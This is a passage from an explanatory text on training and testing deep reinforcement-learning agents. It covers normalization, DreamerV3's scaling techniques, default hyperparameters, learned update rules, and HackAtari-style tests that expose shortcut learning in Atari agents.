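Finally, a network can lose its ability to learn during a long run, which researchers call loss of plasticity. The targets keep changing as the policy improves, and after many rounds of refitting, some units may output zero for every input. These units pass back no gradient, so training rarely reactivates them. Remedies include periodically resetting part of the network and normalizing its activations.

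### Normalizing activity inside the network

Tanaka and Mahmood tested two kinds of normalization, separately and together, on the 59 control tasks described above. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the inputs to a layer's units from each input and divides the result by the inputs' standard deviation. Inputs of 1, 3 and 5 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do inputs of 100, 300 and 500, so a drift in overall scale does not reach the next layer. Penultimate-layer normalization rescales the last hidden layer's output to a length of one. The final layer's weights then limit the size of its output, so an unusual observation cannot produce an arbitrarily extreme action or value estimate.

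For PPO, normalization generally narrowed the spread across seeds or raised the median score, and the combination worked best. For SAC, the spread mostly stayed the same or grew. Tanaka and Mahmood kept the default hyperparameters when they added normalization and limit this conclusion to those settings, so SAC might have benefited after retuning.

The experiment doesn't explain the difference between the algorithms. SAC had a smaller spread to begin with, its networks used a different activation function, and its runs were a tenth as long. An engineer can't assume a technique that stabilizes one algorithm will stabilize another.

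### DreamerV3 and the scale of rewards

Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 agent has three networks. A world model compresses each observation into a code and predicts the codes and rewards that follow each action. A critic estimates returns, and an actor chooses actions. The actor and critic learn mainly from short sequences that the world model generates. Several of DreamerV3's techniques are meant to let the same hyperparameters work when rewards, returns and observations differ in size by orders of magnitude.

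The simplest is a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(1 + |x|)

Symlog compresses large numbers and leaves small ones almost unchanged. Rewards of 1 and 10,000 become 0.69 and 9.21, so the ratio between them falls from 10,000 to about 13. A reward of 0.1 becomes 0.095. Unlike an ordinary logarithm, symlog is also defined for zero and negative numbers, so −10,000 becomes −9.21. Its inverse, symexp, converts predictions back to the original units.

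The preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) lists drawbacks of alternatives to symlog. Truncating large targets discards information. If every reward above 1 counts as 1, the agent cannot tell 1 from 10,000. Dividing by a running average makes the target for the same reward change during training. Symlog avoids both problems because it is a fixed function that keeps different values distinct.

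Symlog can distort the predicted average when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a situation leads to a return of 0 or 10,000 with equal probability. The average return is 5,000, but the average of the two symlog values is about 4.6, which symexp converts to only 99. For rewards and returns, DreamerV3 therefore predicts probabilities over bins whose values are evenly spaced on the symlog scale. It then multiplies each bin's value by its probability and sums the results, which gives about 5,000 here. The size of the training signal depends only on the probabilities, so large returns do not produce large corrections.

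Return normalization deals with a different problem, the balance between reward and exploration. The actor's objective includes an entropy bonus with a fixed weight. If returns run into the thousands, the bonus is negligible, and if they are tiny, it dominates. DreamerV3 therefore rescales the signal for each action:

(R − v) / max(1, S)

Here R is the estimated return after the action and v is the critic's prediction. S is a moving average of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in each batch. Using percentiles prevents a few exceptional episodes from shrinking all the others.

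DreamerV3 divides returns by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but never by less than 1. If that distance is 5,000 points, it divides by 5,000, and if it is 0.01, it divides by 1. This limit matters before the agent has found a reward, when the small differences between returns are mostly noise. Dividing by their standard deviation would magnify the noise until it outweighed the entropy bonus, and the agent would stop exploring. Hafner and colleagues make a similar objection to normalizing the advantage, a common practice with PPO. In the experiment by Adkins, Bowling and White, the PPO variants that normalized the advantage were also more sensitive to their hyperparameters.

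DreamerV3 also balances the training of its world model, which turns images into codes and learns to predict those codes. Codes are easiest to predict when they contain no information, so the pressure to make them predictable has to be limited. Earlier versions needed strong pressure for detailed 3D scenes and weak pressure for simple games in which single pixels matter. DreamerV3 gives this pressure a small fixed weight and switches it off once the prediction error is low enough.

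### One configuration for more than 150 tasks

Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 used a single configuration to learn more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari, simulated robots, 3D mazes and Minecraft. DreamerV3 matched or beat specialised algorithms in most comparisons, and it beat a version of PPO with fixed hyperparameters on every benchmark. This is strong evidence of training robustness across tasks, although the procedure trained a new policy for each task.

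DreamerV3's "single configuration" has some exceptions. The researchers chose the replay ratio, which controls how much the agent trains on each step of experience, to suit each benchmark's step budget. They ran 16 copies of the environment by default, but used one copy on two benchmarks and 64 in Minecraft. These choices mostly reflect compute requirements and benchmark rules, and involve much less tuning than adjusting the learning rate for each game. But someone applying DreamerV3 to a new task still has to choose a replay ratio.

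Hafner and colleagues removed the techniques one at a time on 14 varied tasks, and every removal lowered average performance. Balancing the world model mattered most, followed by return normalization and the binned predictions. Each technique was critical on some tasks and made no visible difference on others, so a researcher who tested only one or two tasks could easily have discarded an essential technique.

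They also varied the network size from 12 million to 400 million parameters and, separately, the replay ratio on two tasks. Larger networks and more training per step both improved the results without changes to other settings. Most algorithms would benefit from this kind of test, because users rarely have the same computing budget as the original researchers.

The fixed settings work well but are not the best for every task. *HarmonyDream* (2023) describes a method that adjusts the balance between the world model's losses during training. Adding it to DreamerV3 improved performance on robot manipulation tasks and in Minecraft.

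There is less evidence about consistency across seeds. Hafner and colleagues used five seeds on most benchmarks and ten in Minecraft, where all ten runs found a diamond within 100 million steps. No earlier algorithm had found one from scratch without human data or a staged curriculum. Still, ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%. A run also counted as a success if it found a diamond at any point.

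An agent can also handle many tasks yet behave inconsistently on a single task. TD-MPC2 borrowed return normalization from Dreamer, but in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments its scores varied more across seeds than those of its predecessor TD-MPC, which predates DreamerV3. Return normalization therefore didn't guarantee consistent scores. The comparison doesn't show that it widened the spread, because the two agents differ in other ways.

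### Better default settings

DreamerV3 changes the algorithm so that one set of hyperparameters works widely. Another approach is to keep the algorithm and choose better defaults. Omi and colleagues derived defaults from JumpStart, their collection of more than 160,000 offline training runs, as follows:

1. For each algorithm and environment, keep the 10% of trials with the highest scores.
2. Pool these trials across environments.
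3. For each numerical hyperparameter, take the median value. For hyperparameters searched on a logarithmic scale, such as the learning rate, take the median of the logarithms.
4. For each hyperparameter with a few named options, take the most common option.

This produces one configuration per algorithm. The median is useful because the best setting in one environment may score well because of luck or some peculiarity of that environment.

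Omi and colleagues tested the new defaults for six algorithms on 25 environments, always excluding the test environments when calculating the defaults. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the policy that produced the data, the interquartile mean was 0.47 with the software library's defaults, 0.70 with the new defaults, and 0.93 with full tuning on each environment. The new defaults therefore achieved half the gain from full tuning without any trials on the new environment.

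They also checked how often each default fell within the range of values that worked well in an environment left out of the calculation. These defaults did so 61% to 83% of the time, depending on the algorithm, compared with 33% to 63% for the library defaults and 52% to 63% for values drawn at random from the search range. By this measure, the library defaults were worse than random choice for at least one algorithm.

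The method treats each hyperparameter separately, which can cause problems when hyperparameters interact. For example, if large networks work only with a low learning rate and small networks only with a high one, the medians could pair a medium network with a medium learning rate, a combination nobody has tested. All the results come from offline learning, so the method would need a separate test in ordinary reinforcement learning.

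### Update rules discovered by machine

Researchers designed all of these techniques by hand, but a program can also search for the update rule, which turns experience into changes in a network's weights. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes an early system that learned a complete rule. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched over formulas for the training loss. Starting from nothing, their program rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the standard method of training estimates on later estimates. Starting from DQN, it found rules that resembled human-designed fixes for overestimated values.

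*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger search at Google DeepMind. Its rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network called the meta-network. The meta-network starts out random, and many agents use it to learn, each in its own environment. The system measures the agents' performance, calculates how changing the meta-network would have improved it, and adjusts the meta-network accordingly. The agents also make extra predictions with no meaning assigned in advance, and the search determines what they are used for. Some came to carry information about upcoming large rewards.

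The researchers first discovered a rule on 57 Atari games, then used it to train agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and on a set of 3D tasks. They then added both sets to the search and tested the resulting rule on three further environments, including the dungeon game NetHack. DiscoRL matched or beat leading hand-designed algorithms on several benchmarks, and the rules improved as the search covered more environments.

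Oh and colleagues freeze the update rule in their "zero-shot" tests on new tasks, but each agent still trains from scratch in its new environment. The tests therefore concern training robustness and don't measure how a frozen policy copes with change. They measure performance across tasks rather than how often runs fail. A search for update rules could target failed runs directly by scoring each rule on its worst runs instead of its average.

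A learned rule is also harder to debug. An engineer can see from symlog's formula how it treats a reward of 10,000, but the meta-network has no such formula to inspect. Researchers also haven't settled on the best way to search for learned rules. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) noted a severe lack of comparisons between the available methods.

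### Training many runs and keeping the best

Engineers who cannot make every run succeed often train several policies and keep the best. This makes sense when they need only one policy, can train in a simulator where failures do no harm, and have the time and compute for the extra runs. With the invented algorithm that scores 800 in 70% of runs and 0 in the rest, four runs give a 99% chance of at least one good policy.

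The practice does not work when the agent learns on the real system, because the failed runs happen there too. It is also poorly suited to a system that needs frequent retraining, since every update requires several runs and a round of testing.

The policy with the highest test score has usually also been lucky, so its score tends to overstate its true return. Suppose five policies all have a true average return of 500, and individual episodes vary with a standard deviation of 100. If an engineer tests each policy on ten episodes and picks the highest average, that average will be about 537. With 100 policies, it will be about 579. The engineer can avoid this bias by choosing the policy on one set of episodes and measuring its return on a fresh set. The same applies to choosing the best checkpoint within a training run. Omi and colleagues avoided that choice by evaluating only the final version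 of each policy, over 100 episodes.

Testing the chosen policy on new episodes gives an unbiased score for that policy, but doesn't show what the training procedure will produce next time. Researchers have to repeat the training with new seeds to find that out. Omi and colleagues did this for settings near the top of their search, using five seeds for each. They also found an approximation that needs less computation, which is to average the scores of the best quarter of settings instead of reporting the single best. The two methods ranked the continuous-control algorithms in nearly the same order.

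Reporting only the best run hides almost all of an algorithm's unreliability. An algorithm that fails in 90% of runs still has a 99% chance of producing at least one 800-point policy in 44 runs. Its published score would be the same as that of the algorithm that needed four runs for the same chance. Readers therefore need to know the number of runs and how many failed. Selecting policies by score also cannot distinguish a Pong policy that follows the ball from one that follows the opponent's paddle if both win every game.

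### Checking that a remedy raised the worst runs

A remedy can narrow the spread by improving bad runs or by worsening good ones. Tanaka and Mahmood use two ratios to guard against the second case. The spread ratio is the spread with the remedy divided by the spread without it. The median ratio is the median score without the remedy divided by the median score with it. A remedy looks good when both ratios are below 1.

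These ratios catch a remedy that drags everything down, but they can miss one that only trims the top. The table shows three invented remedies that all halve the spread:

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Spread ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 200 | 450 | 800 | – | – |
| Remedy A | 500 | 650 | 800 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Remedy B | 200 | 350 | 500 | 0.50 | 1.29 |
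| Remedy C | 200 | 480 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The median ratio reveals the problem with remedy B. Remedy C looks like an improvement on both ratios, although its worst runs are no better and its best runs score 300 points lower. Only the percentiles themselves show that A was the one remedy that helped the worst runs, so a reader needs the 5th percentile before and after the remedy, or every score if there are few runs.

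When runs either succeed or fail, the failure rate is the better check, and failure should be defined the same way for both versions. Comparing failure rates takes more runs than most papers report. A researcher needs about 60 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 30% to 10%. Both versions should also get the same number of training steps and the same amount of tuning.

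## Testing a trained policy on small changes to its environment

A zero-shot test measures whether a frozen policy keeps its score after a small change to its environment. A lower score may mean that the policy is fragile, that the changed environment is harder, or that it awards points differently. Much of the work in designing a test is ruling out the last two explanations.

### The test, step by step

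1. Freeze the weights and measure the policy's return in the original environment over fresh episodes.
2. List the changes that the policy is likely to meet in use.
3. Make one change at a time, in several sizes, and measure the return again with no further training.
4. Adjust for difficulty, at least by measuring how well random play scores in each version.
5. Compare the result with a reference, such as people or an agent trained on the variation.

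Listing the likely changes requires knowing something about where the policy will work. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) sorts the changes a robot may meet by where they enter the control system. A new camera changes the observations, a worn motor changes the force that a command produces, and a heavier load changes how the robot's surroundings respond. The starting position can also change. Any of these can be a lasting shift or noise that varies from moment to moment, and a policy may tolerate one but not the other. Zhao and colleagues also found that picking an algorithm by its training score led to the wrong choice for changed conditions, so it makes sense to list the likely changes before choosing an algorithm.

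Changing one thing at a time makes a failure easier to trace. If a robot falls when both the lighting and the load are new, its engineers can't tell which change caused the fall. Combinations are still worth testing afterwards, since two changes that are harmless separately may cause a failure together.

### Appearance, dynamics and rules

Changes in appearance are the easiest to interpret. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term *observational overfitting* for a policy's dependence on irrelevant features of its observations. Its experiments keep the dynamics fixed and alter only the observations. If the alteration hides nothing the policy needs, the best possible return stays the same, so any drop in return comes from the policy.

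A change in dynamics, such as a faster ball or a heavier pendulum, can make the task harder for any policy. The score from the original environment is then no longer a fair standard, and the test needs a reference score measured in the changed environment.

Changing the rules can change the right behaviour. If a bonus item in a game becomes a penalty, a frozen policy will keep collecting it, but this is not evidence that the policy is fragile. In *JAXtari*, which presents a rebuilt and editable collection of Atari games, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) warn that not every modification is a meaningful test of generalization. They recommend reporting changes in appearance, dynamics and reward separately, and separating simplifications from harder variants.

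### Inside and outside the training range

If a policy trains on pendulums of many lengths, a test can use a new length from within that range or one from beyond it. Testing within the range measures interpolation, and testing beyond it measures extrapolation. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a benchmark around this distinction, using six simulated control tasks in three versions each:

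- The default version has fixed properties. The pendulum, for example, has a length and a mass of 1.
- The random version draws new properties for each episode from a range around the default, here 0.75 to 1.25.
- The extreme version draws them from just outside that range, here 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5.

The benchmark counts successes, such as walking 20 metres, instead of adding up reward. A heavier torso changes a simulated robot's energy use, which is part of its reward, so its return would change even if it walked just as well.

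Packer and colleagues report three numbers. "Default" is the success rate after training and testing on the default version, and "interpolation" is the rate after training and testing on the random version. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of the rates from three pairings in which the test goes beyond the training conditions: default to random, default to extreme, and random to extreme. A geometric mean gives low rates more influence than an ordinary mean does. For example, rates of 80%, 40% and 10% have an ordinary mean of 43% but a geometric mean of 32%.

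The table gives averages over the six tasks. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is related to PPO. EPOpt and RL² are additions designed to improve generalization. EPOpt trains mostly on the worst-scoring tenth of episodes, and RL² uses a network with memory so that the policy can adjust to the version of the environment it is in.

| | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
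| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| PPO with EPOpt | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| A2C with EPOpt | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| A2C with RL² | 46% | 46% | 34% |
| PPO with RL² | 22% | 30% | 21% |

Extrapolation was harder than interpolation for every algorithm that trained successfully, and on some tasks the gap was wide. PPO's rates on Hopper were 86%, 40% and 10%. The additions meant to help often made training fail entirely, so their low extrapolation scores mainly reflect poor training robustness. However, EPOpt helped PPO on average, improving results on the three tasks with continuous actions and worsening them on the other three.

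The difference between the first two columns does not measure how much performance a single frozen policy lost, because the interpolation policy was a different one, trained on varied conditions. Packer and colleagues also chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. The size of a drop therefore partly reflects how far they moved the properties, though the benchmark can still rank algorithms. They also trained policies on the extreme version, and how well those policies did there would indicate how hard it is, but the three summary numbers leave out those results.

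### Early evidence of memorization

The original Atari emulator was deterministic, so the same sequence of joystick moves always produced the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes agents that exploited this by memorizing a good sequence of moves. They reached state-of-the-art scores without using the screen, but did significantly worse when the emulator included a little randomness.

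In 2018 several groups looked for memorization in more ordinary agents. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained policies on between one and 100 starting situations and tested them on 100 new ones in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*. In a task where a simulated arm throws a ball into a box, policies trained on very few box positions did badly on new ones, but five positions were enough to close the gap between training and test performance. When there were five boxes to choose from, a gap remained even after 100 training situations.

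They also tested whether a policy could memorize meaningless rewards. They divided the possible states into regions and multiplied the reward in each by a random number between −1 and 1, which stayed fixed for a given starting situation. Policies trained on a single starting situation learned these rewards. Policies trained on 100 had too much to memorize, and they learned the true task as long as some of the true reward remained.

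*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites experiments with randomly generated mazes in which agents had a high capacity to memorize individual levels. Random starting points and randomly repeated actions were meant to prevent this but often failed.

In 2017, researchers working on a model called Schema Networks tested agents on rearranged versions of Breakout. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, used variations that the makers of the Atari games had built in for human players. They trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default mode of four games, then tested the frozen policies on nine other modes. For comparison, they trained a new DQN from scratch on each mode.

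In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road full of traffic, a policy trained on the default mode scored 31.4 in that mode but only 15.8 in one where some cars speed up and slow down. A network trained from scratch on the second mode scored 29.9, so that mode was almost as easy to learn as the default, and most of the drop came from the policy's failure to generalize. In Space Invaders, the policy trained on the default mode scored 259 when the protective shields moved from side to side, compared with 754 for a network trained with moving shields.

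An agent trained from scratch is not always a usable reference. In a Freeway mode with faster traffic and a harsher penalty for collisions, the default policy scored 0.1 and the network trained from scratch scored 0.0. The mode could still be learned, because a network that started with weights trained on the default game with regularization (methods that discourage a network from fitting its data too closely) reached 25.4 after further training on the new mode. Since a reference agent can score poorly because its training failed, training robustness matters even in a test of model robustness.

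Farebrother and colleagues also tested copies of the Freeway policy saved throughout training. In two of the three modes, the score rose and then fell as training on the default game continued. Regularization raised the frozen policy's score in all the Freeway modes, for example from 15.8 to 20.6 in the mode with changing car speeds, but gave mixed results in the other games.

### How HackAtari edits a game

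If an agent scores lower on a harder variation of a game, the cause is unclear, because even a sound policy might do worse there. Blüml and colleagues therefore designed most of HackAtari's variations to be easier than the original games, or at least no harder. If people do as well as before on a variation and an agent does much worse, added difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

The source code of the original games is not public, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory, such as the positions and speeds of objects, while a game is running. In Pong, for example, it uses the ball's horizontal speed to detect when the ball is heading towards the agent. During that time, it keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous vertical position, so the paddle stands still. The agent can then no longer rely on watching the opponent instead of the ball.

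Other edits stop all the cars in Freeway, remove the monkeys and coconuts that threaten the player in Kangaroo, or line up the drifting ice blocks in Frostbite and stop them. One edit moves the shields in Space Invaders to the right by one or three pixels, which players often don't notice. HackAtari has more than 224 variations of 33 games. It can change only what a game keeps in memory, so it can't, for example, move the ladders in Kangaroo. JAXtari avoids this limit by rewriting the games' code.

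The main experiment covered 17 games and 32 variations, according to the paper's full list (one passage gives 30). Blüml and colleagues tested DQN, three of its extensions (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA, an algorithm in which many copies of the policy gather experience in parallel. They trained the PPO agents themselves and took the others from public collections. All the agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games only. Each played 30 episodes of every version of the games, ten with each of three seeds.

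During both training and testing, the emulator ignored the agent's new action 25% of the time and repeated the previous one. This guards against memorized button sequences, because a sequence of ten different moves would have only about a 6% chance of being carried out unaltered. An agent has to respond to the screen to do well, but it may still respond to the wrong thing on it. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball whether or not the agent's actions repeat, so an agent can keep relying on the paddle.

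### Scoring the change

Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play from each result before comparing them:

change = [(variation score − random score in variation) − (original score − random score in original)] / |original score − random score in original|

Suppose a policy scores 400 in the original game and 115 in the variation, and random play scores 20 in both. The policy is 380 points better than random in the original and 95 points better in the variation. The change is (95 − 380) / 380, or −75%. A change of −100% means the policy is no better than random play in the variation.

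Subtracting random play's score matters most when a variation makes points easier to get. In one variation of Asterix, random play scored 2,063 instead of 219. DQN's score fell from 10,212 to 3,812, a loss of 63%, or 82% after the subtraction.

The formula does not adjust for a change in the highest possible score. If a variation halved the length of the game in the invented example, a policy that played just as well as before might score 200 instead of 400, and the formula would give −53%. The comparison with people or another agent is needed to detect such cases.

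The formula is also unreliable when a policy's original score is close to that of random play. Percentage changes for Bowling mean very little, because the paper lists a random score of 63, well above the 23 found in earlier work and above the original scores of five of the six agents.

### What happened to the agents and the people

To compare agents directly with people, Blüml and colleagues chose 15 games and one variation of each. They recruited players online, and 160 completed the study. After excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical problems, they analysed 128, or about eight per game, though one passage of the paper gives 134. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15.

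The table gives scores in the original game and then in the variation.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar: player becomes a paint roller | 115 → 360 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Asterix: player becomes Obelix | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
| Bank Heist: police cars replace two banks | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Bowling: changed pins | 110 → 192 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 |
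| Boxing: player turns red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks stay still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
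| Pong: opponent often stands still | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| River Raid: restricted shooting | 2,407 → 13,223 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner: no mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. Their score fell slightly in Bank Heist, where extra police cars chase the player but each robbery is worth more. In Ms. Pac-Man it fell by 37% after the correction for random play. Blüml and colleagues suggest that players were tired, since most had already got slightly worse between practice and the first test, or that they had learned safe routes that did not exist in the new maze, which would be a human version of overfitting. The agents' scores fell far more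 in the new maze, with PPO down 98% and IMPALA down 87%.

IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep agents did worse overall. Excluding Bowling, the published scores show losses of more than half in nine of 14 games for IMPALA, 12 for PPO and 13 for DQN. In Kangaroo, PPO and IMPALA scored no points with every danger removed. Blüml and colleagues note that agents in this game prioritize killing enemies over reaching the kangaroo's child, which is the player's goal.

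The tests also included agents that receive information about objects, such as their positions and types, instead of the raw screen. Changes of colour had very little effect on these agents. The best of them, SCoBots, which makes its decisions with a decision tree, lost less than 30% of its performance in nine of the 15 games. But most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in all the object-based agents, which shows that a policy can learn the wrong response to objects even when it is given their positions.

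Delfosse and colleagues later repeated the test with PPO on 15 games in JAXtari. Using the same formula, they found drops across most modifications, including simplifications. Their agents trained for only 10 million steps and without repeated actions, so memorized sequences may have mattered more than in HackAtari. The result still shows that the drops are not a side effect of editing the console's memory.

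### What a drop shows

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently learn shortcuts, choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. Their results support part of this conclusion well. Stopping the traffic in Freeway doubled people's scores but cut PPO's by three quarters, so a more difficult game is unlikely to explain PPO's drop.

The 15 variations were chosen partly because most agents did badly on them, so it is less clear how common such failures are. Again excluding Bowling, PPO lost more than half its performance in 12 of the remaining 14, but in only seven of the 16 other variations tested. Turning Breakout's bricks red, for example, did not hurt PPO's performance. The failure rate of seven in 16 is more representative, and still high for changes this small.

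Details of a variation can also reverse which agent does better. HackAtari has a second Freeway variation with stopped cars, in which they stop at the edge of the screen. PPO scored 39 in this variation, better than in the original game, while IMPALA fell from 33 to 11. In the other stopped-car variation, PPO had fallen to 8 and IMPALA had scored 35. Testing only one of these variations would have led to the wrong conclusion about one of the agents.

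People have several advantages in this comparison. They already know that a stationary car is safe to walk around, while the network has seen only moving cars. A policy that avoids cars in general and one that relies on their usual movements can earn the same return in the original game, so training does not favour the general one. Blüml and colleagues accept that people have such knowledge, including a rough understanding of physics and of what other players want, and argue that designers should build more of it into agents.

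People also kept learning during the test, which a frozen policy cannot do. They always played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and the paper's sample instructions for Freeway told players that the cars would be stopped. Most were beginners with plenty of room to improve, while PPO already had 99 points in Boxing, where 100 is a knockout, so it could hardly do better. These differences could explain part of the human improvement, but they don't explain why trained agents' scores fell to zero.

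A change that looks small to a person may be large in the network's input. The PPO agent receives the screen in greyscale, where pure red becomes a dark grey about 30% as bright as white. In Boxing, the player's boxer is normally white and the opponent black, so turning the player red may make the two much harder to tell apart. Delfosse and colleagues note that even minor differences in how two simulators implement a game can stop a policy from transferring between them.

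When the screen is shrunk to 84 pixels across, moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels becomes a shift of about one and a half. That shift reduced DQN's performance by 91% but PPO's by only 19%, so the effect must depend on how each network had learned to use the shields as well as on the size of the change in the input.

IMPALA is the main exception to the claim that deep agents fail. Its average over all the variations, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, stayed above the human reference, even though its performance fell sharply in many of them. That reference comes from professional game testers playing the original games. IMPALA outscored the recruited beginners, who played the same variations, in only five of 15 games. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its way of collecting data and its smoother updates may have helped, but it also had a different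 network, so the cause can't be determined from this comparison.

Someone deciding whether to use a policy can act on a large drop in performance without knowing its cause, because the policy will fail in those conditions regardless. Explaining the drop takes more evidence. Human performance on the simplified games shows what a user would reasonably expect of a competent player, but not what the same network could have learned. Training new agents on these games, as Farebrother and colleagues did with the built-in modes, would help to show what the network could learn, but the HackAtari study did not include this training.

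## Finding which cues a policy relies on

When a policy scores lower in a changed environment, several faults could be responsible, and each needs a different fix. To find the fault, a researcher works out how the policy would behave under each explanation, then builds a test in which those behaviours differ.

### Four causes and how to separate them

| Cause | What the policy does | Test | Sign of this cause |
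|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized actions | Replays a sequence of moves that worked in training | Repeat some actions at random, or vary the start | The score collapses although nothing looks different |
| Unvisited states | Acts well only in situations that its own play leads to | Start it partway through another agent's successful run | It fails where the other agent succeeds |
| Shortcut | Responds to a cue that accompanied the right action in training | Separate the cue from what makes the action right | Its actions follow the cue |
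| Wrong goal | Skilfully pursues something that coincided with the reward | Move the rewarded object elsewhere | It goes competently to the wrong place |

The causes overlap, because a wrong goal is a kind of shortcut and narrow experience makes shortcuts more likely. If an agent has seen only the states along its usual route, a background colour may happen to coincide with the right action in all of them. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that training on more of the states an agent can reach breaks such accidental correlations.

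The clearest test for a shortcut is to pair each task with a different task's cue. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes this test for robots that follow instructions. In training, task A always appears with visual cue A, and task B with cue B. The test pairs the instruction for task A with cue B, and the instruction for task B with cue A. The *shortcut rate* is the percentage of test episodes in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the instruction. If a robot succeeds in 20% of test episodes, a shortcut rate of 70% means it has mostly learned to follow the cue, while a rate of 5% means most of its failures have some other cause.

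### A familiar environment in an unfamiliar state

A policy can fail even when the environment has not changed. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, trained 160 agents to control four simulated bodies. They let each agent run 200 times, kept its 100 best runs and picked five moments from each of those runs. At those moments, another agent took over the body and had to continue for a set number of steps without falling. The physics and the task stayed the same, and the first agent could nearly always continue from these states.

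On Humanoid, a simulated human body, PPO agents failed from 3.9% of their own states but from 81.6% of the states reached by other PPO agents that differed only in their random seeds. In the same comparison for SAC, the figures were 0.9% and 38.0%. Lan and colleagues found that each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in its own posture, so an agent taking over from another had to correct the posture to avoid falling. On Ant, a four-legged body that is hard to tip over, PPO's failure rate was only 3.5%.

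An experiment tested this explanation by starting some of SAC's training episodes from states it had visited earlier. SAC's failure rate in the relay test fell by more than two thirds in most settings, so lack of experience was a large part of the problem. Training against disturbed observations was a poor substitute. Humanoid agents trained that way with a variant of PPO still failed when started from 77.0% of one another's states.

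SAC's value estimates partly predicted failure. In Humanoid relays between SAC agents, the estimates averaged 103 in states from which the agent went on to fail and 305 in states from which it succeeded. But the estimates varied widely within both groups, so an alarm based on them would miss some failures and stop some runs that would have succeeded.

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an earlier test of this kind in the Atari game Amidar, using positions reached by people and by other agents, as well as positions that the game could never produce. Failures in those last positions matter less to someone who plans to use the policy only in the ordinary game.

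### Watching the wrong paddle in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) measures how closely the opponent's paddle in Pong follows the ball. A random policy played for 100,000 frames, and the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, recorded every tenth frame, had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more dependable signal.

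A person can follow a SCoBots agent's decision tree to see why the agent moved. In Pong, this showed that the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

An ordinary network has no such tree to read, so Delfosse and colleagues tested it by hiding the opponent, which kept playing unseen. The scores of both the networks and SCoBots fell to about the level of random play. Yet saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's output, had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so anyone looking at them would have thought the networks were playing sensibly.

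Hiding the paddle leaves some doubt about whether the networks relied on it, because they had never seen a screen without one and the unfamiliar image itself might have disrupted their play. Blüml and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the paddle, which keeps everything visible. DQN's score fell from 19 to −15, about as far as PPO's. IMPALA lost only three points, so it probably relied on the paddle much less.

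The ball provides enough information to play Pong without the shortcut of tracking the opponent. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from SCoBots' list of objects and retrained the agent, it scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible.

### What saliency maps can and cannot show

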